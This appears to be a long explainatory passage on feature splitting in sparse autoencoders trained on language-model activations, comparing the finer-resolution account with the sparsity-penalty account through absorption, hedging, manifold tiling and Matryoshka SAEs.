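With the TopK method, the average firing rate necessarily falls as the dictionary grows if k stays fixed. Exactly k of n latents fire on every token, so the average latent fires on a fraction k/n of tokens. In one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, k is 32 and n is 131,072, so the average latent fires once in 4,096 tokens. Doubling n would make this once in 8,192. The rate falls whether the added latents divide old subjects or cover new ones, so the drop isn't evidence of splitting.

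The paper also points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation vector. We would learn nothing about the model's structure from it. Lower error in a larger dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee that its finer latents are meaningful.

In one of the paper's tests, the researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling base64 from other text or recognising a particular European language. For each task, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. On GPT-2 small, the average result generally improved as the number of latents increased.

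If broad latents routinely split and left nothing broad behind, the best single latent for base64 should get worse, because each narrower latent would fire on only part of the base64 text. The improvement is mild evidence against that. But many of the 61 tasks are narrow, such as detecting the phrase "social security", and a larger dictionary is more likely to have a latent for those, so gains on the narrow tasks could hide a decline on the broad ones. Scores for the base64 task alone, at each dictionary size, would show whether the split that Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023 also happens in GPT-2.

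## The first explanation: a larger dictionary as a finer resolution

Bricken and colleagues explained feature splitting with a conjecture that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of features, which they also call the "true features". Many of these would come in groups of similar features, whose directions lie very close together in the model's activation space. A real dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it represents roughly the same features with less specific latents. As the dictionary grows, separate latents for the members of a group can replace the one latent that represented them all.

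A small calculation shows why an SAE that is short of latents would merge similar features first. Suppose two features have directions of length one, are equally common and never appear together. If the cosine similarity of their directions is $c$, the best single direction lies midway between them, and the share of each feature's squared length that it misses is

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

For two features with a similarity of 0.9, this is 5%. For two at right angles, it is 50%.

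By the same formula, a spare latent that separates the similar pair lowers the loss by 0.05 each time one of the two appears, while a spare latent for a feature the dictionary lacks lowers it by up to 1 each time that feature appears. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, splitting is the better use of the latent only if the pair appears at least 20 times as often as the missing feature. A dictionary can therefore have a hundred latents for a word as common as "the" and none for many rarer things, even if both kinds of feature are real.

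### Why similar features would lie close together

The conjecture requires features to cluster. In the earlier model, which Bricken and colleagues call the isotropic superposition model, feature directions are evenly spaced. They came to believe from the 2023 results that this model lacked something crucial.

They suspect that features cluster mainly because they require similar predictions. For example, a feature that fires on full stops should promote tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter. If the model has several such features for different contexts, they all need to promote those tokens and may do so through similar neuron activity.

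Interference also does less harm within such a group. Suppose a full stop in a recipe slightly activates the feature for full stops in news reports. Most of the unwanted effect is on tokens that should become more likely anyway, so training does little to push the two directions apart.

Features can also end up close together because they often fire together. This explanation fits the base64 letter and digit latents less well, because they respond mostly to different tokens and so should rarely fire at the same time.

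Closeness is still weak evidence for the conjecture as a whole, because the latents would also be close together if the transformer had one direction for base64 and each latent combined that direction with something else.

### Consequences of the conjecture

If the conjecture is right, choosing exactly the right dictionary size matters less than it might seem. An SAE with too few latents would "fail gracefully", as Bricken and colleagues put it, by showing the true features at a coarser resolution. In the example of the similar pair, the SAE would lose 5% of each feature and the distinction between the two.

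A small dictionary could then summarise a large model. Bricken and colleagues suggest using coarse latents to find the broad categories of a model's behaviour and finer ones to investigate the details, as they did with base64.

The conjecture also explains both oddities that had looked like bugs. It treats the latent for every " P" as several features merged into one, and the three base64 latents as finely split features that make sense on closer inspection. This flexibility is also a weakness, because hardly any single latent could be evidence against the conjecture if one that seems too broad counts as merged and one that seems too narrow counts as split. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents, so good scores don't settle the matter either.

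Comparing dictionaries is more useful. Together, the narrow latents in a family should fire wherever the coarse latent fired, though nobody has measured this for the early examples. The coarse latent's decoder direction should also be close to an average of theirs, weighted toward the latents that fire more often.

Larger dictionaries should also agree with one another more than small ones do. Two SAEs with too few latents can group the same features in different ways, but they can't once every feature has its own latent. Bricken and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why some latents in A/1 have no close match in B/1, the twin transformer's dictionary: the SAEs grouped the same features differently, or the two transformers learned different features. They compared A/1 and B/1 at only one size, so the comparison can't show whether agreement improves as dictionaries grow.

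### Splitting should eventually stop

If the idealized set of features is finite, splitting must end once each feature has its own latent. Further latents would have nothing left to separate, so the number of base64 latents, for example, should level off. Bricken and colleagues gave no exact count of base64 latents for dictionaries larger than A/1, so we don't know whether the number levels off.

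Even a count that kept rising wouldn't refute the conjecture, because the idealized set might be larger than any dictionary trained so far. A count that levelled off would be more informative, provided the SAE still had spare live latents and had been trained on enough base64 text.

Most latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, and the training method explains this better than a shortage of features does. The dictionary still lacked latents for many London boroughs, which suggests that it had not run out of features to learn. OpenAI's researchers also kept most latents alive in their GPT-4 dictionary by training it differently.

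The sparsity penalty complicates the prediction. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof suggests that the penalty can reward directions that reconstruction doesn't need, so splitting might continue after the dictionary has found every feature.

### What "resolve" meant in 2024

Templeton and colleagues wrote of the dictionary size needed to "resolve" a concept, but they were describing a somewhat different result.

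A stronger telescope can resolve a double star, showing two points where a weaker one shows a single blur. It can also detect a star too faint for the weaker telescope. The 2023 conjecture describes something like the first case, in which the larger dictionary separates what the small one already covers. The San Francisco latents are an example. The 2024 frequency threshold is closer to the second case, because it concerns whether a concept has any latent of its own, as with the earthquake latents.

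Templeton and colleagues lean towards the view that Sonnet has many features and larger dictionaries reveal more of them, which would explain both results. But several latents can jointly specify a concept, so a dictionary that lacks a latent for a feature may still represent that feature.

### A circle cut into ever more pieces

Bricken and colleagues had reservations about their conjecture. They took no position on whether a model fundamentally consists of features or whether features are only a convenient description of it, and they doubted that there is always a "correct number of features" to find.

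The direction of a feature manifold can change continuously, for example with the angle of a line in an image, so no finite number of directions matches all of its points exactly. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this might be why they kept seeing more splitting.

The simplest example is a circle of radius one. If $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around it, the worst-placed point is halfway between two neighbouring latents, $180/n$ degrees from each. With only one of these latents active, the squared error at that point is $\sin^2(180°/n)$. The two together can reconstruct the point exactly, but their activations add up to $1/\cos(180°/n)$, whereas a latent pointing straight at it would need an activation of only 1.

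| Latents on the circle | Worst-case angular error | Squared error with one latent active | Total activation with two latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.017 | 1.009 |
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.001 | 1.0005 |

Covering a manifold with latents in this way is called tiling. Every extra latent on the circle reduces the error or the penalty a little, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding them. The latents don't correspond to separate features, because rotating the whole set around the circle doesn't change the loss.

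*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that trained SAEs tile an artificial circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent fired on its own arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Tiling can also leave too few latents for rarer features. In a simulation with one slowly saturating manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

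When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the origin, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis, which would be four for a circle. This is probably because an SAE's encoder can't separate angle from length. A vector of length 2 at 60 degrees to a latent's encoder direction has the same projection onto that direction as a vector of length 1 pointing along it. A threshold that excludes the first also excludes the second, which makes it hard for a latent to respond only to a narrow arc.

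Dense tiling should leave many latents with a near-identical neighbour, but in several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only a small fraction had one. In some of those SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When the researchers checked these latents in one SAE, all the neighbours were dead. This makes very fine tiling unlikely to be common there. It doesn't rule out coarser tiling, because latents evenly spaced around a flat circle are that similar to their neighbours only if there are at least 26 of them.

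### Days of the week

The best-known circle in a language model represents the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days formed a circle in calendar order in the reconstructions from one group, and the months did the same in those from another.

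They had reasoned that an SAE would use many latents for such a circle. Two directions are enough to span its plane, but both would have to be active for most points. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE is likely to learn more directions, each closer to some of the points.

The circle affects Mistral 7B's answers. Engels and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

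However, their plots from ordinary text showed only clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent days. To test whether the circle could represent times in between, they added phrases such as "very early" and "very late". These phrases moved the activations towards the previous and the next day, and they took this as evidence that time was represented continuously.

More recent work casts doubt on that interpretation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. When the model predicted an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by only about a minute. Moving it the same distance off the circle,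 along the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

They also looked for ordinary text that fills the gaps. They took about 50,000 web excerpts ending in a day's name and swapped in each of the other six days. Different contexts moved all seven days together but barely rotated them. After the researchers subtracted this shared movement, seven separate clusters remained. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, since it mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle.

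Gupta and colleagues also made small changes to the activation in an early layer and measured the effect in a late one. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them, which suggests seven separate states. They caution that it isn't yet clear how reliably low sensitivity marks where real activations lie.

A circular arrangement of averages therefore doesn't by itself imply endless splitting, and days of the week seem to be a case where splitting could stop. An SAE gains nothing from placing latents where no activations fall, so a latent for days of the week should split by day into no more than about seven latents, although those could still split by context.

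### Character counts and years

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more continuous example. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line already contains.

The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance. Changing the activation within those six dimensions to match another count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses the curve.

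Their main dictionary, a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once), covers the curve with ten latents. One fires at counts of about 35 to 55, for example, and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together, the ten latents reconstruct all 150 averages well.

Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, even though this is the kind of case where Bricken and colleagues' worry should apply. They suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the divisions can develop. A circle has no such point. The model's imprecision may also matter. Classifiers trained to read the count from its activations were typically off by about five characters, so latents that divided the curve much more finely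 than that would have little to distinguish.

Some of the splitting was by another variable. Three latents fired at counts of roughly 20 to 45, but one did so on lines of any width, one fired more on wide lines, and one fired more near the end of the line.

The result is mixed evidence for the 2023 conjecture. The divisions are stable, as one would expect if the dictionaries had found a fixed set of features, but the model seems to track one quantity rather than ten separate properties. If the base64 latents stopped splitting at some dictionary size, that wouldn't prove that each one matched a feature of the transformer.

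Dictionary size isn't the only thing that determines how finely an SAE divides a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data containing 48 known manifolds, keeping the dictionary at 512 latents and varying how many could be active at once. With few active latents, the SAEs broke the manifolds into pieces. With a moderate number, a small group of latents represented each manifold as a whole, and with many, redundant latents overlapped.

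In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs covered manifolds with many local, partly redundant latents. Years were an exception to this purely local pattern. Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and latents that carried information about the decade. An SAE can cover a century with 20 latents if it combines ten digits with ten decades, but it needs 100 if every year has its own latent. SAEs can find a compositional code even though a local code would activate fewer latents for each year.

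They also found that latents covering different parts of one manifold need not have similar decoder directions. Grouping latents by direction failed to separate colours, days and temperatures, but grouping them by which ones fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better. The San Francisco family, which Templeton and colleagues found by comparing directions, could therefore be missing some members.

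### Whether the early examples are manifolds

Nobody appears to have shown that any of the early families is a manifold, and for some it seems unlikely. A base64 token either is a single digit or isn't, and there is no gradual transition between the first byte of an Arabic letter and the last.

"The" in technical writing is a better candidate for indefinite splitting, because technical subjects can blend into one another. For example, a paper on the symmetries of spacetime is partly algebra and partly gravitation. If the transformer represents such mixtures with intermediate directions, increasingly large dictionaries could keep dividing the range between the two subjects without ever reaching a final set of latents.

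Drawing on the weekday experiments, one could test this by collecting passages that range from pure algebra to pure gravitation and recording the MLP activations on "the" in each. If the activations cluster around a few points, there may be a fixed number of features to find. If they spread evenly along a curve, the latents in A/2 probably just divide it at convenient points.

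## The rival explanation: the sparsity penalty produces the splits

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture assumes that the transformer has groups of similar features. The rival explanation doesn't require such groups, only the incentive from the two-neuron example, in which an SAE with a spare latent lowered its loss by giving a combination of features its own direction. The argument dates from 2024, and later work has added proofs and experiments.

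### What a combined latent saves

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at full strength. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature activates both at 1, so the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of 2. The two directions add up to a vector of length √2, so a single latent in that direction gives the same reconstruction with an activation of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%. The reduction grows with the number of features, since the total activation for *n* such features is *n* with separate latents but only √*n* with a single combined latent.

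The combined latent reduces the sparsity penalty only if the two original latents are inactive when both features are present. A standard encoder can keep them inactive with negative weights. If each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, encoder rows of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) make each original latent fire only when its feature appears alone. A row of (1.41, 1.41) with a bias of −1.41 makes the combined latent fire only when both appear.

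A spare latent could instead represent a feature that the dictionary lacks. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair appears, while a latent for a missing feature of the same length lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature appears. The combined latent is therefore the better use only if the pair is about 16 times as common as the missing feature. With a coefficient of 0.3, the pair needs to be only about five times as common. The resolution account gave a similar ratio, 20 to 1, for two features with a cosine similarity of 0.9, so a hundred latents for "the" and none for many rarer things would fit either account.

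Combined latents also form clusters. If "the", algebra and gravitation have perpendicular directions, a latent for "the" in algebra and one for "the" in gravitation share one of their two components, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

One pair of features can even produce several latents. A single combined direction fits only one ratio of the two features' strengths, so if the ratio varies from token to token, a large dictionary can lower the training loss by adding latents for other ratios.

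### Absorption

The sparsity incentive is strongest when one feature appears only together with another. Every token for "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for both properties would have to fire two latents on each one. The SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and stop firing the general latent on those tokens. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), because the specific latent absorbs the general feature's direction.

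They first produced it in artificial data with four perpendicular features, using an SAE with four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features appear only when the common one did, without changing how often it appeared. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent came to point along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

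Absorption occurred in this dictionary even though it had exactly as many latents as features, so an SAE of the right size may still fail to find them.

Absorption doesn't require perfect nesting. When the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature's latent still fired on tokens with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in an SAE that directly limits the number of active latents, because replacing two active latents with one leaves room for another.

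Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss for perfectly nested features. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent takes over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The reconstruction stays perfect at every δ, while the activations on a token with both features add up to 2 − δ. Their proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer, which the 2023 SAEs didn't allow. With directions of length one, the sum is

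$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds for those SAEs too.

### First letters in Gemma 2

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers needed a property whose value they knew for every token. They chose first letters and used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They prompted it with a few words and their first letters, followed by another word whose first letter it had to give, and recorded the residual stream at that last word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

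No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S over other letters. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing what remained had no significant effect.

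They tested for splitting differently, by training a classifier on the single latent that best identified a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted the letter as split if adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the letter's tokens that the classifier finds. For L in one dictionary, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. One of the first two latents fires on tokens starting with a lowercase l, and the other on tokens starting with a capital L. For N, adding latents after the first made little difference.

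This test finds splits within one dictionary, without comparing it to a smaller one. The L split is also harmless, since the distinction between upper and lower case is useful in a language model, but the dictionary lacks a latent for what the two cases have in common.

Sparser SAEs, which have fewer active latents per token, split letters more often. Absorption was more common in both sparser and wider SAEs. If larger dictionaries only described the model in finer detail, a general latent shouldn't become less reliable as specific latents are added. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and they doubt that tuning width or sparsity can remove it. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it requires the general latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to have by far the largest effect.

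In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "her", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. The general latent remained, but with exceptions, much like the main Arabic latent of 2023, which doesn't fire on the prefix "al-".

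### Hedging, or what a small dictionary gets wrong

A dictionary that is too small can distort features as well. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, and A's latent fires at 1 whenever A is present. Leaving the penalty aside, the best the SAE can do about B is to add the average amount of B that goes with each case. The decoder bias supplies the average for tokens without A, and A's latent adds the difference:

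$$P(B\mid A)-P(B\mid\text{not }A)$$

If B appears on 30% of tokens with A and 10% of tokens without it, the latent's decoder direction contains 0.2 of B (the difference between the two rates) for every 1 of A. If A and B are independent, the rates are equal and the direction contains no B.

Chanin and colleagues called this effect hedging in 2025. Shi and colleagues list it alongside splitting and absorption in their survey of how recovery methods fail. The coarse latent may then be the artefact. A latent in A/0 could blend correlated features that A/0 had no room to represent separately, and it would appear to split in A/1 because A/1 represents those features separately.

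We can't tell which account is right by comparing decoder directions. Under the resolution account, a coarse latent's direction should be close to a weighted average of its family's directions. Under hedging, it should be much the same, because the latent blends correlated features in proportion to how often each appears.

Adding latents reduces hedging, but it also adds specific latents that can absorb general ones. Hedging therefore sets a lower limit on dictionary size and absorption sets an upper limit, and there may be no size that avoids both. The same dictionary can hedge on rare features and absorb common ones.

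### Why a nested latent cannot last

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result about what must be true of any dictionary at an optimum. Dorrell keeps the 2023 loss but drops the encoder, so the latents can take whatever non-negative activations minimize the loss on each token.

Take any two latents in such a dictionary, and let θ be the angle between their decoder directions. Let $z$ be the second latent's activation and $\bar z$ its average over all tokens. Then the following must hold:

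$$\min_{\text{first off}}\frac{z}{\bar z}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max_{\text{first off}}\frac{z}{\bar z}$$

The minimum and maximum cover only the tokens where the first latent is off. If the condition fails, some small change to the activations and directions lowers the loss.

Unrelated latents pass easily. A latent that fires at a steady strength on 1% of tokens has $z/\bar z$ equal to 100 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. If it sometimes fires without the other latent and both are sometimes off, the range runs from 0 to 100, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2.

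Now suppose the first latent is for dogs and the second is for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value 0. The condition then requires cos θ to be 1, which means the two latents have the same direction and aren't separate.

The formula for absorption shows the problem with any other angle, at least for perpendicular directions. If the labrador direction tilts towards the dog direction by a small amount δ, the dog latent's activation on labradors can fall by δ, while the labrador latent's activation rises by only about δ²/2. The tilt does no harm elsewhere because the labrador latent never fires without a dog.

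Splitting solves the problem by replacing the general latent with one for each breed, while absorption narrows the general latent to dogs other than labradors. In both cases, the new latents are mutually exclusive, so none is nested inside another. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". Mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions meet the condition as long as all of them are off on some tokens.

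The result also applies to the loss that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet. They let decoder directions vary in length and multiplied each latent's penalty by its direction's length. Dorrell shows that this version has the same optimal dictionaries, apart from scaling. The change may have improved training, but it didn't remove the incentive to split.

### Splitting in the wide limit

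Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same activation vector, replacing them with a third latent that points along their sum would reduce the sparsity penalty. If latents are plentiful, there is no obvious point at which these replacements stop helping. Dorrell considers the limit of this process, in which at most one latent needs to fire on any vector.

The number of latents this takes depends on how many rays the data occupies. A ray is a line extending in one direction from the decoder bias, and all vectors on the same ray can share a latent, which fires more strongly for points further out. Vectors very close to the bias need no latent, because the penalty for using one would exceed the error it removes. In a test on data shaped like a flat cross, Dorrell gave the dictionary 30 latents, and it used only four, one for each arm.

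A language model's activations are unlikely to lie on a few rays. If each of the 8 billion or so vectors used to train the 2023 SAEs were on its own ray, the limit would require 8 billion latents, roughly 60,000 times as many as A/5 has. No real dictionary is close to that size, so the result is best read as showing which way the loss pushes. We therefore can't take continued splitting as a sign that the model has more features to find.

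A real SAE's encoder should slow the process, because it can't separate angle from length and so can't easily confine a latent to one ray. Dorrell's limit doesn't include that constraint.

### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. The test used about 65,000 tokens of web text similar to the SAE's training data. The roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens form 14 million ordered pairs, and none of these pairs broke the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none broke it.

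The condition can fail when the SAE is given unfamiliar activations. Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2 and found 22 violations at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. French Wikipedia text also produced violations. There, a latent that responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely that latents for certain grammatical words ended up nested inside it. On English text, those grammar latents fire almost only when the foreign-word latent is off.

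The SAE has no strictly nested pairs on the kind of text it was trained on, as the theory predicts. However, an SAE trained on a model with no nested features would also pass this test, and the test doesn't compare the latents with what GPT-2 itself represents. The test is also lenient, because a single token on which the specific latent fires without the general one can be enough for a pair to pass.

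The frequency cutoff also matters, because narrow latents are the most likely to be nested. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the Pile, so even the lower cutoff would exclude a latent that fired only on Arabic script.

Dorrell acknowledges several limits. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. The main results concern the loss without any particular encoder. The GPT-2 experiment tested pairs of latents and some larger sets, but far from every possible set.

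### Counting bits instead of active latents

Sparsity looks like a poor measure of a good explanation in the wide limit, because it favors a dictionary that memorizes its data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead, the number of bits needed to send someone the latent activations. A dictionary with more latents needs more bits to specify which ones are active. For GPT-2, they estimate 1,405 bits per token for a typical SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active at a time. Sending the raw activations would take 5,376 bits, and a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would take 13,993.

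This gives a point at which splitting stops paying. Suppose features A and B each appear on 10% of tokens. The choice is between a latent for each feature and three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. For a latent that fires with probability $p$, the average number of bits is the entropy

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Working this out for different amounts of overlap gives:

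| Tokens with both features | Active latents per token, separate | Active latents per token, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The split always reduces the number of active latents, but it saves bits only when the features appear together on at least about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. If "the" is about as common in physics as elsewhere, the description is shorter with one latent for the word and another for the subject. For similar reasons, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider it undesirable to split "P" into dozens of latents for different contexts.

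Nested features are harder. Suppose that 10% of tokens concern animals and 5% concern birds, all of which are animals. Separate latents for animals and birds take 0.755 bits, while latents for birds and for other animals take 0.573. Minimizing description length therefore favors absorption in an ordinary dictionary, as the sparsity penalty does. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by changing the code so that the bird latent's state is sent only when the animal latent is active. The new code takes 0.569 bits, and they show that it is always shorter than the absorbed version.

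One experiment compared the description lengths of SAEs with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary whose latents looked like pen strokes. The latents of sparser dictionaries resembled whole digits from the dataset, and those of denser ones resembled small fragments.

None of this contradicts the rival explanation. The 2023 and 2024 SAEs weren't trained to minimise description length, so their training could still reward splits that increase it. The result is more useful for choosing between finished dictionaries.

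### When the number of latents levels off

A toy experiment provides better evidence against endless splitting. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They then trained SAEs with between half and 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. As the dictionary grew, the number of "effective features" levelled off when the L1 coefficient was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when it was 0.01.

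They interpret the plateau as the network's real structure and the continued rise as arbitrary subdivision. If they are right, some splitting comes from too weak a penalty, the opposite of what the rival explanation predicts. In Gemma 2, by contrast, Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in sparser SAEs. The two results may reflect different effects. A weak penalty does little to stop an SAE from spreading one property over several redundant latents that fire together, while a strong penalty encourages latents that fire separately.

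The measure also differs from a count of live latents. Bereska and colleagues calculate each latent's share of the total activation and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. If 50 latents equally share 99% of the activation and another 50 equally share the remaining 1%, all 100 are live, but the measure is only about 53. A dictionary could gain many rare latents with little effect on this number.

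Their SAEs used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which they note can prevent absorption, whereas the 2023 SAEs had separate weights. The plateau is therefore good evidence that splitting can stop in a simple network with a suitable SAE, but it provides little evidence about whether the base64 or "the" latents would stop splitting.

### Nested dictionaries

If the training objective causes the splits, changing the objective should reduce them without any change to the model. Bussmann and colleagues tried this with Matryoshka SAEs. Their main version, for Gemma 2 2B, has 65,536 latents. Training requires the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. If a general latent among the first 2,048 stopped firing on "short" because a later latent covered the word, the smaller group would reconstruct the activations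 less accurately.

With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one latent for each letter, while the ordinary SAE used about three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

The ordinary SAE in this comparison was a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents and has no L1 penalty. The result therefore concerns the effect of requiring sparsity in general rather than the specific L1-penalized loss used in 2023.

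Bussmann and colleagues present their method as a remedy, and their results show that these problems aren't inevitable. The results are also some of the best evidence for the rival explanation. Gemma 2 was the same in both cases, so at least two of the three latents per letter depended on how the SAE was trained.

Fewer latents aren't always more faithful, though. A single latent for the letter L doesn't distinguish lowercase l from uppercase L, a difference the model surely represents somewhere. The first 2,048 latents also have to reconstruct everything by themselves, so we would expect hedging. A general latent in a Matryoshka SAE might have no holes but still contain parts of other features.

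### The base64 latents reconsidered

Dorrell opens with the base64 split and asks whether it is evidence that networks don't encode hierarchies. It probably isn't, because the loss breaks up hierarchies even when the network has them.

This explains why none of the three base64 latents in A/1 is known to fire on all base64 text, as A/0/45 seems to do. A latent for digits in base64 would be nested inside a general base64 latent, and the two couldn't both survive training under the sparsity penalty. The letter latent, A/1/2357, looks like the result of absorption, since it doesn't fire on the single digits that activate A/1/2364.

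This explanation also accounts for the similarity between the decoder directions of the letter and digit latents. If the general base64 direction and the digit direction are perpendicular and equally strong, the letter latent can point along the base64 direction and the digit latent along the sum of the two, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71.

The ASCII latent, A/1/1544, provides a test of this explanation. At an optimum, it must sometimes fire without the letter latent, and absorption should make the letter latent weak or silent on encoded text. Bricken and colleagues don't report how often the two fire together. If the two latents regularly fire together at full strength, and A/1/1544 hardly ever fires alone, the penalty hasn't had the predicted effect.

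However, even if the penalty produces the split, the transformer's MLP activity must still differ between digits and letters in base64. The penalty can only change how the SAE divides up the activations it receives, so the digit latent couldn't fire on single digits and stay off on letters if those activations were the same. The saving from 2 to 1.41 likewise assumes that two components are present to combine. The rival explanation casts doubt only on whether the transformer has a separate feature for the combination.

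The digit latent's lower logit weights for digits suggest that the transformer also uses the difference between digits and letters in base64. To test this, researchers could remove that difference from the MLP activity on single digits in base64 and see whether the transformer then gives more probability to another digit coming next. If it does, the transformer was using the difference, whether or not it has a dedicated feature for digits in base64.

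## How the early examples fared in later tests

Later researchers have mostly looked for splitting in other models instead of re-examining the latents in the 2023 and 2024 reports. The closest follow-ups used gelu-1l, a public transformer that also has only one layer.

### Another one-layer transformer

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on gelu-1l's MLP activations. This dictionary is the same size as A/2, but gelu-1l's MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, so relative to the layer it is only as wide as A/1. Six of the first eight latents that fired on at least one token in 10,000 seemed interpretable. A few of the latents Nanda describes fire on a single token, such as " though", so latents of this kind aren't unique to Anthropic's transformer.

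The rare latents made up about 60% of the dictionary, and Nanda couldn't interpret them. Nearly all their encoder rows pointed in the same direction, and a second SAE trained with a different random seed had almost the same shared direction. Excluding the rare latents leaves only about 6,600, so a dictionary's nominal size can be a poor guide to how finely it divides features. The replication supports the claim that SAEs find interpretable latents in a one-layer model, but it doesn't test splitting because Nanda used only one dictionary size.

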